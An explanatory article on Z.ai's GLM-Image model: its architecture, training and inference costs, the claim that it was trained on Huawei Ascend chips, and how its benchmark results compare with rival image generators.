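# GLM-Image: Z.ai's image model trained on Huawei Ascend chips

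## What Z.ai released and how the model works

GLM-Image generates images from a written description, with or without reference images. The Beijing company Z.ai released it on 14 January 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run the model. It specialises in rendering legible, correctly spelled text inside images, which matters for posters, slides and annotated diagrams. The release also drew notice for the hardware used to train the model. Z.ai and Huawei presented GLM-Image as the first state-of-the-art multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) trained from start to finish on Chinese chips.

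Z.ai began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University. It goes by Zhipu in China and was called Zhipu AI abroad until it rebranded in 2025. Its main products are the GLM language models. The company has been on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, since January 2025. It listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 8 January 2026, six days before it released GLM-Image.

Ascend is Huawei's family of AI chips. Z.ai used them in Atlas 800T A2 servers alongside Huawei's Kunpeng processors, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). MindSpore is Huawei's software framework for building and training models, an alternative to PyTorch. According to MindSpore's release-day announcement, *智谱联合昇腾+昇思，开源首个自主创新算力底座训练的多模态SOTA模型* (2026), this equipment was used for the autoregressive half of the model.

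Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Z.ai's *GLM-Image* model card states that the image tokenizer and vision weights, which come from an earlier project called X-Omni, remain under the Apache 2.0 licence instead. Customers can also pay Z.ai per picture to run the model for them. TMTPost's *Zhupu, Huawei Open China’s First SOTA Multimodal Model Trained on Domestic Chip* (2026) reported a price of 0.1 yuan at release, and Z.ai's API guide for *GLM-Image* lists it as $0.015.

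The downloadable model can generate images from text or work from existing images, including editing a photograph, transferring a style, and keeping a person or object recognisable from one picture to the next. The API guide lists text as the only input, so anyone who wants the editing functions has to run the model themselves or find another host.

### From prompt to picture

GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, split between two parts. An autoregressive generator (9 billion parameters) plans the image, and a diffusion decoder (7 billion) renders it.

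Like a language model writing a sentence, the generator predicts one token at a time from the sequence so far. Its output is visual tokens. Each is a number from a fixed codebook and stands for the content of one image patch. The codebook has 16,384 entries, according to Hugging Face's *GlmImage* library documentation.

The generator first turns a text prompt into about 256 tokens that serve as a small preview of the image and set its layout. It then produces 1,024 to 4,096 more tokens, depending on the image's size, that represent the same scene in smaller patches. It samples each token at random from the more likely candidates, so one prompt can yield many different compositions. Z.ai's default settings are a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p cutoff of 0.75, and the company warns that a higher temperature makes the results more varied but less stable.

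Only the second, longer run of tokens goes to the decoder. Hugging Face's sample code removes the preview first, so the preview affects the picture only by influencing the tokens that follow it.

The diffusion decoder starts from random noise and removes it in steps, 50 of them in Z.ai's sample code. It does this on a compressed version of the image, which a small final network expands into pixels. Wen, Ye and Liu (2026), in *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization*, write a single step as

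v = F(xₜ, h, p, t)

where xₜ is the noisy image at noise level t, p is the grid of visual tokens enlarged to the decoder's finer grid, and h encodes the shapes of any letters to be drawn. A noisy image is a mixture of a clean image x₀ and noise ε, in the proportion xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε. The decoder's output v estimates the difference ε − x₀, the direction that leads from picture to noise. The software moves the image a short way in the opposite direction and repeats. The tokens and letter shapes stay the same throughout, so the plan holds steady while the picture sharpens around it.

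The number of tokens depends on the picture's dimensions. Each token covers a square of 32×32 output pixels, so both sides of an image must be multiples of 32. The main example in Z.ai's *GLM-Image* README is a recipe illustration 1,152 pixels wide and 1,024 high. It needs 36 columns and 32 rows of tokens, which is 1,152 in total, or roughly 1,400 with the preview. A 1024×1024 picture needs 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens and a 2048×2048 picture needs 64 × 64 = 4,096, which are the two ends of the range.

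The tokenizer cuts images into patches of 16×16 pixels, so the generator works at half the final width and height, and the decoder doubles both. The recipe illustration took 1,152 tokens instead of the 4,608 it would have needed at one token per 16×16 patch of the final image.

The plan is very compressed. Choosing one of 16,384 entries takes 14 bits, so 1,152 tokens hold about 2 kilobytes, compared with about 3.5 megabytes for the uncompressed picture. The decoder therefore has to supply nearly all the fine detail.

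### The reasons for the design

Earlier generators of this kind often used reconstruction tokens, which a network learns by compressing an image and rebuilding it as exactly as possible. These tokens keep a great deal of texture that has little to do with the prompt, so a model predicting them from a description has to guess at near-random detail. Z.ai chose semantic tokens, which also carry meaning. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens" to teach AI the difference* reports that they indicate whether an area is text, a face or background.

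Z.ai reports a training loss of about 3 with semantic tokens, compared with about 7 with reconstruction tokens. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If Z.ai used the natural logarithm, as is usual, a loss of 7 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,100, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. Guessing at random among 16,384 possible tokens would give a loss of 9.7.

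The comparison shows that semantic tokens are much easier to learn. It does not by itself show that they make better pictures, since a token that holds less information is also easier to predict. The decoder has to supply whatever the tokens leave out, so the design works only if the decoder does this well.

The preview addresses a problem with high-resolution images, which Z.ai says were less controllable when the model generated them directly. A model that generates thousands of tokens in order must finalize the first patches long before it reaches the last, and the preview gives it a rough version of the whole scene to refer to.

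Rendering text in images requires additional help, because 14 bits per patch cannot specify the strokes of small letters. Chinese is harder to render than English because it has thousands of characters, many of them dense, and one wrong stroke can produce a different character or one that doesn't exist. Z.ai's API guide calls the typical failure "forgetting characters while writing".

To address this, the model uses a small glyph encoder, Glyph-ByT5, which reads the requested wording character by character and passes a description of each character's shape to the decoder. The encoder processes only text in quotation marks, so Z.ai tells users to quote any text they want drawn. In *GLM-Image*, mlboydaisuke, a developer who converted the model to other software, found that quoted passages take a separate route through this encoder. The conversion omits the encoder, and mlboydaisuke advises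 against using prompts with quoted text. The decoder has no other large text encoder. Z.ai reasons that the semantic tokens already convey what the prompt asked for, and omitting a large encoder saves memory and computation.

When GLM-Image edits pictures, its generator and its decoder each receive the reference images. The generator takes them with the written instruction and can accept several at once, for example to place a man from one photograph beside a child from another. In Hugging Face's sample code, it then generates the new image's tokens without a preview. The decoder receives the references both as semantic tokens and as compressed image data, from which it can copy details that the tokens have lost. It processes each reference once and stores the intermediate results for reuse. The news site The Decoder contrasts this with Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, which relates the reference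 and the new image to each other in full, and reports that Z.ai believes the shortcut saves computation without noticeably harming detail.

### How Z.ai trained it

Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from large data sets. Post-training then adjusts the model, for example by rewarding better outputs. Developers often shorten training by starting from the weights of an earlier model, which is called initialisation.

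Z.ai built much of GLM-Image on earlier work. The autoregressive generator started from GLM-4-9B-0414, one of the company's text models, so it could already process a prompt before it was trained to produce images. Z.ai expanded its vocabulary to include visual tokens. The tokenizer uses weights from X-Omni. The decoder is based on the design of CogView4, Z.ai's previous image generator, and the glyph encoder also predates GLM-Image.

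Z.ai trained the generator on images in three stages, at successive resolutions. It then post-trained the model's two parts separately with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model produces several outputs for the same prompt and a scoring program grades each one. An output's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

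DeepLearning.AI's *Refining Words in Pictures* lists the rewards. For the generator there were three:

- a vision-language model judged how well the image matched the prompt
- a character-recognition model scored the legibility of the writing
- HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences, rated visual appeal

The decoder's rewards concerned finer detail. One was LPIPS, which measures how closely an output resembles a reference image, and another came from a model that checked whether hands were anatomically correct. The decoder also shared a character-recognition reward with the generator, which makes sense because the generator sets the position and size of the text and the decoder draws the strokes. According to the news site The Decoder, this split let Z.ai adjust content and visual finish separately.

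Z.ai has not disclosed what data it trained the model on, how many chips it used or how much computation the training took. DeepLearning.AI notes that Z.ai has not named the character-recognition and vision-language graders either, so an outside group could reproduce the method only roughly.

### What it costs to run

Running a finished model to produce outputs is called inference, and at release GLM-Image was slow at it. Z.ai's README gives these measurements for a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip:

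| Task | Output size | Images at once | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image | 512×512 | 1 | 27.30 | 34.26 |
| Text-to-image | 1024×1024 | 1 | 64.34 | 37.82 |
| Text-to-image | 1024×1024 | 4 | 108.22 | 52.09 |
| Text-to-image | 2048×2048 | 1 | 252.59 | 45.08 |
| Image-to-image | 1024×1024 | 1 | 58.64 | 37.83 |
| Image-to-image | 2048×2048 | 1 | 274.51 | 45.08 |

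One H100 takes 64 seconds to make a picture, so it makes about 56 an hour, for which Z.ai would charge 84 cents. Generating four at a time raises the charge for an hour's output to about two dollars. Z.ai probably serves its own customers with faster code than it first published, and TMTPost reported that a speed-optimised version was on the way.

The README is inconsistent about memory. It says the model requires a single GPU with more than 80 GB, or several GPUs, yet the highest figure in its table is about 52 GB, and the H100 normally has 80 GB in total. The lower figures are more credible. Sixteen billion parameters at two bytes each take up 32 GB, close to the 33 GB given for the weights in *GLM Image*, a guide from vLLM, another serving project. Z.ai's model card also describes a setting that keeps idle parts of the model in ordinary memory, which reduces GPU memory use to about 23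 GB but slows generation. With that setting, a 24 GB consumer card should be just enough, although The Decoder repeated the 80 GB requirement and concluded that consumer hardware would not be sufficient.

The generator can account for most of the time it takes to make a picture. In August 2026, contributors to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, published timings on Huawei Ascend chips in LMSYS's *Full-Stack Performance Optimization of AR+DiT in SGL-Diffusion* (2026). A picture originally took 154.6 seconds on one chip, with the generator spending 122.8 seconds producing tokens and the decoder spending 31.6 removing noise. The contributors moved the generator onto software designed for language models and left the decoder unchanged, which cut the token stage to 46.6 seconds and the total to 78.3. Spreading both parts over four chips cut the total to 35.2 seconds.

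The contributors also found that processing pictures in batches made the generator more efficient but not the decoder. Producing tokens for 16 pictures together took only 44% longer than for one, while decoding 16 together took nearly 18 times as long as decoding one. On a 16-chip machine, they therefore used two chips to produce tokens in batches and ran a decoder on each of the other 14, one picture at a time. Output rose from 0.2 to 0.74 pictures a second.

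Wen and colleagues, at Tsinghua, used distillation, in which a smaller or faster student model learns to imitate a teacher, to train a decoder that needs four steps instead of the original's 50. They left the generator and glyph encoder unchanged.

The student stayed fairly close to the teacher on general composition, scoring 0.84 against 0.88 on GenEval, which tests whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. Text rendering, the model's main attraction, got much worse. On CVTG-2K, which tests writing in several places within one image, the student got 50% of words right and the teacher 91%. The teacher's score matches Z.ai's published figure to four decimal places, so Wen and colleagues probably copied it rather than measuring it again. Even reaching 50% required special training on a mixture of synthetic text and the teacher's own pictures. A previous four-step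 method reached 17%.

The gain in speed is harder to judge. Wen and colleagues report 1.7 seconds per picture on an Nvidia A100, down from 5.8 for the original. Z.ai measured 64 seconds on an H100, which is a newer and faster chip. Wen and colleagues' timing is meant to include the token stage, but their two figures imply that everything outside the denoising steps takes only about 1.4 seconds, which is implausibly little for a 9-billion-parameter model that has to produce over a thousand tokens one by one.

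The Ascend timings suggest a smaller benefit. Cutting the decoder's 31.6 seconds by the same factor of 12.5 would save about 29 seconds, or 19% of the original 154.6-second total. With the faster token stage, the same saving would reduce the total from 78 seconds to about 49.

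## What was trained on Huawei hardware

The timings on Huawei hardware show that both halves of GLM-Image run on Ascend chips. But the claim that drew attention in January was about training, which is much more demanding than running a finished model. Z.ai and Huawei made a broad and a narrower version of that claim, and most English-language reports repeated only the broad one.

### The wording of the claim

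In its release-day post, MindSpore called GLM-Image the first state-of-the-art model trained 全程 ("throughout" or "over the whole process") on an "independently innovated" computing base. "Independently innovated" is a common Chinese phrase for domestic technology. The post's explanation covers only the model's "autoregressive structure", which the developers built on Atlas 800T A2 servers with the MindSpore framework, from data preprocessing to large-scale training. Z.ai's Chinese announcement also has a headline about full training on domestic chips, but its details cover only the autoregressive structure. Z.ai's English technical post does not mention Ascend.

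The two statements are consistent if "the whole process" refers to stages of work and not to parts of the model. On that reading, the companies claimed that every stage of the generator's training ran on Huawei hardware and made no specific claim about the diffusion decoder. Readers will take the English word "entirely" to cover every part as well as every stage.

"Autoregressive structure" seems to mean only the autoregressive component of GLM-Image, because the list in MindSpore's post that contains the hardware claim also describes the architecture as a hybrid of autoregressive and diffusion components. But the phrase may loosely refer to the entire system, since the post opens by calling GLM-Image as a whole a "discrete autoregressive image generation model".

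English-language reports omitted this limit on the first day. TMTPost described a model "fully trained on domestic chips" and applied the phrase about data preparation and training to the whole model. Trivium China's *Zhipu debuts image model trained fully on Huawei chips* (2026) described it as "trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips". According to tech360.tv's *Zhipu AI Advances China's Chip Independence With Huawei-Trained Model*, a rewrite of a South China Morning Post report, Zhipu stated that the "entire training process" used the Atlas server. Luz Ding of Bloomberg more carefully attributed "fully trained using domestic chips" to the company. The Decoder also attributed the claim, but described Z.ai's use of the Atlas 800T A2 as only likely, although MindSpore had named it explicitly.

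eWeek went furthest. It called GLM-Image "China's first fully domestically-trained AI model", without the words "state-of-the-art" and "multimodal", and wrote that Z.ai had built its wider AI ecosystem "using entirely domestic infrastructure". The GLM-Image announcement does not support that. In the same week, tech360.tv cited a person familiar with the matter who said it remained to be determined whether Ascend chips would work for Z.ai's flagship language models, such as the coming GLM-5.

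The broad claim in these outlets' reports was in the companies' own headlines. Z.ai may also have told reporters more than it published. However, tech360.tv quotes only one remark by a Zhipu spokesperson, who expresses a general hope that the project will be a useful reference for others exploring domestic computing power and does not mention the decoder.

### The claim, part by part

The evidence is strongest for the autoregressive generator, because MindSpore's statement about it is explicit. But Z.ai started the generator from the weights of its text model GLM-4-9B-0414, and neither company's announcement identifies the hardware used to train that model.

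This gap is significant because developers usually train language models of this size on several trillion tokens, so the text model may well have taken more computation than the image training that followed. If Z.ai trained GLM-4-9B-0414 on Nvidia chips, most of the computation behind the generator could have run on American hardware, and MindSpore's statement about GLM-Image would still be accurate.

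Z.ai took the image tokenizer from X-Omni, a project at the Chinese company Tencent. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it from an existing image encoder, SigLIP2-g, which turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, and a quantizer, which replaces each list with the nearest codebook entry. They trained the combination on image-understanding tasks with a small language model attached, then froze it. The main text of their paper, *X-Omni*, does not name the hardware they used.

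*SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the encoder's family was trained on 40 billion examples using up to 2,048 TPUv5e chips, which are Google's own AI processors. At least one component of GLM-Image therefore descends from weights trained on American chips. Z.ai needed this encoder to convert its training images into tokens, and the finished model uses it whenever a user supplies a reference image.

That rules out the strictest reading of "trained entirely on Chinese chips", in which every weight in the model was trained on Chinese hardware. Few people would hold Z.ai to that standard, since developers routinely reuse published encoders. A more reasonable reading is that Z.ai did all its own training for GLM-Image on Ascend chips. Whether this is true depends mainly on the diffusion decoder.

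Neither MindSpore's post nor Z.ai's English technical post says where Z.ai trained the decoder, but there is indirect evidence that at least some of that training took place on Ascend. MindSpore writes that its features improved performance for the "GLM-Image series" in data processing, pre-training, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also describes an operator that reduces swings in the loss late in diffusion model training. The generator is not a diffusion model, so it would be odd to mention this operator if Z.ai had trained only the generator on Huawei hardware.

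Neither point is conclusive. The passage about the operator describes what Huawei's software library offers, but MindSpore does not say that Z.ai used the operator on the decoder. The mention of reinforcement learning fits the narrow reading too, because the generator's reward models score finished pictures, so a decoder has to run during that stage even if it is not being trained. On the day of release, Huawei also published a package for running GLM-Image on its inference servers, but this too shows only that the decoder runs on Ascend.

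It seems plausible that Z.ai trained the decoder at least partly on Ascend, and the companies' headlines would be misleading if it did not, but the companies have not said so directly. Developers also typically try many smaller models before the final training run while settling on a design, and the companies did not say in their announcements which chips Z.ai used for those experiments.

### What Huawei changed to speed up training

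MindSpore's post is more specific about software. It describes three groups of optimisations, all of which reduce the time that expensive chips spend waiting.

The largest reported gain came from changing how the server sends work to its chips. In an Atlas server, ordinary processors run the training program and send operations, such as a matrix multiplication, to the Ascend chips. In the flexible "dynamic graph" mode that Z.ai used, the software prepares these operations one at a time as the program reaches them. For each one, the processor runs the Python code, works out the dimensions of the result and sends the operation to the chip. When a single thread does all three steps in turn, it can fall behind the chip, which then sits idle.

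Huawei's software turns the steps into a pipeline. While one part of the processor dispatches an operation, another works out the dimensions for the next, and a third runs the Python code for the one after that. If the steps take times a, b and c, the processor can issue an operation roughly every max(a, b, c) instead of every a + b + c. MindSpore reports that this improved training performance by 20%. If "performance" means throughput, the same work took about 17% less time (1 − 1/1.2).

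The next change lets chips calculate and communicate at the same time. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data, for example to combine the corrections that each has calculated from its own share of the examples. With a single queue of tasks, they have to alternate between calculating and communicating. The software gives each kind of task its own queue, or stream, and both streams draw on one pool of memory. Separate groups of chips can also have their own communication streams, so their traffic doesn't interfere. MindSpore reports a 10% gain.

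The last group consists of fused operators, which combine several operations into one. One of these is for tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the calculations of a single layer. The chips communicate mainly through AllGather, which collects the pieces of a result from all the chips, and ReduceScatter, which adds up partial results and gives each chip one slice of the total. The fused operator overlaps these transfers with the calculation, and MindSpore reports a 15% improvement in communication efficiency.

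This figure applies only to communication, so it is not comparable with the other two. If communication took up a fifth of the training time, making it 15% faster would shorten training by about 2.6%.

The operator for diffusion models belongs to the same group. It combines AdamW, a standard method for updating a model's weights, with an exponential moving average, which maintains a second, smoother copy of those weights. After each update the software calculates

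θ̄ ← βθ̄ + (1 − β)θ

where θ is the current set of weights, θ̄ is the running average and β is a number slightly below 1. A single noisy update barely moves the average. MindSpore claims more stable convergence from this operator but gives no figure.

MindSpore gives no baseline for these percentages. It presumably compared its software with and without each feature, but it does not name the earlier version, the number of chips or the part of GLM-Image it measured. It also does not say whether the gains combine. If the first two were independent, they would multiply to 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32, or 32% more throughput. None of the figures compares Ascend with Nvidia, or MindSpore with PyTorch. A large gain from removing idle time can also mean that the software was inefficient to begin with.

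tech360.tv reported that few developers use MindSpore, Huawei's framework, compared with PyTorch and TensorFlow, despite encouragement from Beijing. Training on MindSpore tests more of Huawei's technology than running PyTorch on Huawei's chips would.

### The missing numbers

Neither company has published the number of chips, the length of the training run, the number of training tokens or the cost. They also have not reported how often hardware failures interrupted the work, or utilisation, which is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training achieved. *Refining Words in Pictures* points out that these gaps make it difficult to compare Huawei's efficiency with Nvidia's.

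Other developers have disclosed at least the size of their clusters. *PanGu-Draw* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports training an image generator on 256 Ascend 910B cards. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports training a later image model on 224 accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon.

A rough calculation shows why the missing numbers matter. It is an illustration, not an estimate of what Z.ai did. Training a model of this kind takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

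C ≈ 6 × N × D

If Z.ai trained the 9-billion-parameter generator on a trillion tokens, training would have taken 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 5.4 × 10²² operations. A trillion is a reasonable assumption because Geng and colleagues pre-trained X-Omni, which has a similar design and started from a 7-billion-parameter language model, on about 713 billion tokens.

The calculation also needs the speed of the chips. MindSpore's post does not specify which Ascend chip was in Z.ai's Atlas 800T A2 servers, but it was probably the 910B. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, a third-party specification sheet, lists Huawei's claimed peak for that chip as 320 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. A Huawei datasheet hosted by CMC (2021), a Canadian microelectronics organisation, gives 2 to 2.56 quadrillion for an older Atlas 800 with eight of the original Ascend 910 chips. That is 250 to 320 trillion per chip,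 so the assumed peak would be about right for either generation.

With 1,000 chips running at 30% of a peak of 3.2 × 10¹⁴, training would take

5.4 × 10²² ÷ (1,000 × 0.30 × 3.2 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 562,500 seconds

or about six and a half days. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Training tokens | Chips | Share of peak speed | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 713 billion | 1,000 | 30% | 4.6 days |
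| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 30% | 6.5 days |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 15% | 13 days |
| 1 trillion | 256 | 30% | 25 days |
| 5 trillion | 1,000 | 30% | 33 days |

The figures leave out the decoder, the original text model and any failed runs. They also leave out reinforcement learning, which probably used relatively few tokens. Geng and colleagues ran 200 steps with a batch size of 512 and 16 pictures per prompt, or at most about 1.6 million pictures. At 1,400 tokens per picture, which is typical for GLM-Image, that would be about 2.3 billion tokens. But generating tokens one by one uses chips inefficiently, so this stage could take longer than the token count suggests.

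Every case in the table is consistent with the published claim, but each would support a different conclusion about Ascend. A run of about a week on 1,000 chips would show that the hardware and software work together well enough to train a useful model. It would be little evidence that Huawei can keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months, which is the harder problem in training the largest models. If the chips reached only 15% of their peak, Z.ai would have needed twice as many chips, or twice as much time, as at 30%. Without utilisation and failure rates, outsiders cannot tell whether Ascend was competitive with other chips or only good enough to finish the job.

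### Whether GLM-Image was the first

In 2023 Huawei trained PanGu-Σ, a language model with about a trillion parameters, on 512 Ascend chips, so GLM-Image was not the first large model trained on them. eWeek is therefore wrong to call GLM-Image the "first fully domestically-trained AI model". tech360.tv also names iFlytek, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2019, among the few developers that had publicly disclosed training on domestic chips.

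PanGu-Σ handled only text, so it does not contradict a claim about multimodal models. PanGu-Draw is a closer precedent because it generates images from Chinese or English descriptions. Lu and colleagues at Huawei published the 5-billion-parameter model in December 2023, two years before GLM-Image. If a text-to-image model counts as multimodal, PanGu-Draw was an earlier multimodal model trained on Ascend.

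PanGu-Draw's developers also called it state-of-the-art. It scored 7.99 on FID, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), while the older open model SDXL scored 11.93. Lu and colleagues described PanGu-Draw as the best released model on this measure, although two unreleased systems did better. In their user study, PanGu-Draw averaged 4.58, close to 4.69 for OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

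PanGu-Draw also used foreign components, including SDXL's network for converting between pixels and compressed images and an existing English text encoder. But GLM-Image relies on an encoder trained elsewhere too, so the companies cannot exclude PanGu-Draw for that reason without excluding their own model.

GLM-Image does differ in that it accepts pictures as input, came from a company other than the chipmaker, and has an autoregressive main component. MindSpore also calls it the first open-source discrete autoregressive image generator of "industrial" quality. The adjective matters because X-Omni was an earlier open model of the same type.

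The "first" can also only apply to what developers have disclosed. ByteDance, for example, has not revealed which chips it used to train its image generator Seedream 4.5, according to tech360.tv. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that GLM-Image was the first publicly disclosed open-weight model to lead other open models in text rendering after its developer trained the autoregressive part on Ascend, starting from an existing language model. Even this claim depends on the benchmark results.

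## How its images compare with those of other models

At release, GLM-Image was among the best open models at spelling short pieces of text correctly, which is what Z.ai's main tests measured. Outside teams that judged whole pictures or much denser text ranked it well below its main rivals. In one outside evaluation, professional annotators placed it last of 18 models.

### Z.ai's own tests

Z.ai's best-known result is on CVTG-2K, a set of 2,000 English prompts introduced in *Investigating Text Insulation and Attention Mechanisms for Complex Visual Text Generation* (2025). Each prompt requires two to five pieces of text in one picture, as on a poster or a street with several signs. Character-recognition software reads the picture, and word accuracy is the share of requested words that it finds spelled correctly. There are also two secondary scores, one that gives partial credit for nearly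 correct spellings and one that measures how well the whole picture fits the prompt.

Z.ai reported a word accuracy of 0.9116 for GLM-Image, compared with 0.8990 for Seedream 4.5, a closed model from ByteDance. *Z-Image* (2025) reported 0.8671 for the open model of the same name. GLM-Image's lead over Seedream is about one word in 80, and some of it could be chance. If word accuracy varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two models' averages over 2,000 prompts would have a standard error of 0.2 × √(2 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.006. The lead over Seedream would be about twice that, and the lead over Z-Image about seven times.

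LongText-Bench, from the X-Omni project, tests longer passages, which the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes as 30 to 50 English words or more than 60 Chinese characters. A vision-language model transcribes each picture, and the score compares the transcript with the requested text. GLM-Image scored 0.979 in Chinese and 0.952 in English, just below Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Alibaba's open model Qwen-Image. Seedream 4.5 did better in Chinese. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) also ranks Seedream 4.5 first in Chinese, ahead of a model that scored 0.985.

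Z.ai also ran three tests of general quality, and GLM-Image trails several open models on all of them. OneIG-Bench scores several abilities separately, including prompt-following and text rendering, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). DPG-Bench uses 1,000 detailed prompts, and TIIF-Bench tests how well models follow instructions of varying complexity.

Z.ai's tables list a Google model as "Nano Banana 2.0". This is most likely Nano Banana Pro, which Google announced in 2025. Google announced a model called Nano Banana 2 in 2026, but Z.ai published its tables only two weeks into that year. Later papers use "Nano Banana 2.0" for the newer model and list Nano Banana Pro separately.

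These scores support "state of the art" only for text rendering, not for images in general. Even for text rendering, Z.ai's table omits a smaller open model that scored higher on CVTG-2K. The *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Ovis team, reported a word accuracy of 0.9200 for that model in November 2025, about seven weeks before GLM-Image came out. GLM-Image therefore led the models in Z.ai's table, but on published figures it never led all open models on CVTG-2K. Its Chinese LongText-Bench score better supports a claim to lead open models.

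### Tests by others

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, compared 18 models on 1,000 prompts that they developed with professional artists, half of them short and half long. The researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen-Image models compete with GLM-Image. Professional annotators rated each model from 1 to 10 on five qualities. An automated judge, which the team trained on more than 130,000 expert-labelled pictures, scored the models from 0 to 100. Some of the results were:

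| Model | Annotators' average (1–10) | Automated judge (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 9.10 | 64.69 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.63 | 59.45 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 5.50 | 56.78 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5.45 | 52.06 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 3.37 | 50.81 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.70 | 49.23 |
| GLM-Image | 2.40 | 48.19 |

The annotators put GLM-Image last on all five qualities, with scores that ranged from 2.20 for technical quality to 2.69 for following the prompt. The automated judge also ranked it last overall, but only 0.07 points behind Kling Image 2.1. It put GLM-Image last on just one quality, following the prompt.

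The two scales partly explain why the judge found a much smaller gap. The judge marks a picture on up to 56 criteria, giving 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for excellent. A picture that passes every criterion but excels at none gets 60, slightly more than Nano Banana Pro's average. The annotators gave one overall impression for each quality and used most of their scale. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two methods, which means that both put the models in a similar order, but it doesn't measure whether they agree on how far apart the models are.

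Alibaba chose the prompts and criteria, so it could have shaped the test to suit its own models. But the results don't look like simple favouritism, because the annotators ranked the original Qwen-Image second to last and put models from OpenAI and Google in the first four places.

A second test covers the kind of work for which Z.ai promotes GLM-Image. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *BizGenEval*, tested 26 models on slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. The team came from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, and Microsoft had no model among the 26. Each of the 400 prompts has 20 yes-or-no questions about the finished picture. Ten are easy and concern basic layout, prominent features and the gist of the text. The other ten are hard and concern fine detail. Each set of ten has its own score:

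score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of errors)

Five errors out of ten are therefore enough for a score of zero. With scores multiplied by 100, GLM-Image averaged 1.4 on the hard questions and 15.3 on the easy ones, while Nano Banana Pro averaged 76.7 and 93.7.

Each error lowers a score by 0.2, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers. Since a score can't fall below zero, the average number of errors is at least (1 − score) ÷ 0.2. For GLM-Image, that is at least 4.9 errors on the ten hard questions and 4.2 on the easy ones. For Nano Banana Pro, the minimums are 1.2 and 0.3.

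GLM-Image ranked 18th of the 26 models on the hard questions, and ninth of the 16 open ones. It did better than X-Omni and Google's Imagen 4. It scored highest on layout, with 5.4 on the hard questions and 43.2 on the easy ones. On text it scored only 0.2 and 4.4, while Z-Image scored 2.8 and 45.0. On the easy questions, it scored between 22 and 28 for slides, web pages and posters, but 0.5 for charts and 1.5 for scientific figures.

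Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the judge in this test, and Google's own image models took the top two places. The team compared Gemini's judgments with people's on a sample of questions and found 91% agreement. The sample covered five models, including one from Google, but not GLM-Image.

### Why the results differ

The benchmarks differ most clearly in what their prompts require. CVTG-2K gives credit word by word, while a question in BizGenEval can require a whole paragraph to be exactly right. One published example checks a 31-word passage. A model that got each word right with probability 0.9116, independently of the others, would get all 31 right only 0.9116³¹ ≈ 6% of the time. Errors tend to cluster, so the true chance would be higher, but a model can still do well on CVTG-2K and badly on BizGenEval. BizGenEval's prompts for text, layout and visual attributes are also long, typically 200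 to 1,400 tokens.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some models show the reverse pattern. *UltraText Bench* (2026) tests dense text in English and Chinese. Each picture has four to twelve pieces of text, totaling 944 characters on average. The benchmark uses the judge from Qwen-Image-Bench with different criteria, and its overall score depends mainly on whether the text is correct, complete and readable. The table compares its scores with those for the text questions in BizGenEval and for CVTG-2K. Several of the CVTG-2K scores come from *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), a report by the Chinese company HiDream.ai on its open model of that name.

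| Model | CVTG-2K word accuracy | BizGenEval text (hard / easy) | UltraText Bench (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1-Image | 0.9128 | not tested | 45.56 |
| GLM-Image | 0.9116 | 0.2 / 4.4 | not tested |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.8990 | 41.4 / 72.4 | not tested |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.8926 | 1.0 / 43.0 | 41.03 |
| Z-Image | 0.8671 | 2.8 / 45.0 | 61.92 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.8569 | 8.6 / 41.0 | 37.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.8288 | 0.6 / 17.6 | 41.27 |
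| Nano Banana 2 | 0.7875 | 83.4 / 94.6 | 97.00 |

Nano Banana 2 has the lowest CVTG-2K score in the table and by far the highest scores on the two harder tests. CVTG-2K probably undercounts its correct words, since a model that actually misspelled one word in five could hardly reproduce long paragraphs so well. *UltraText Bench* points out that scores from character-recognition software depend on the font, the size of the lettering and the type of image, so a model that draws plain, well-separated letters may have an advantage over one with more elaborate designs. HiDream.ai may also have tested Nano Banana 2 with unfavourable settings. Either way, a high rank on CVTG-2K is weak evidence that a model is better at text in general.

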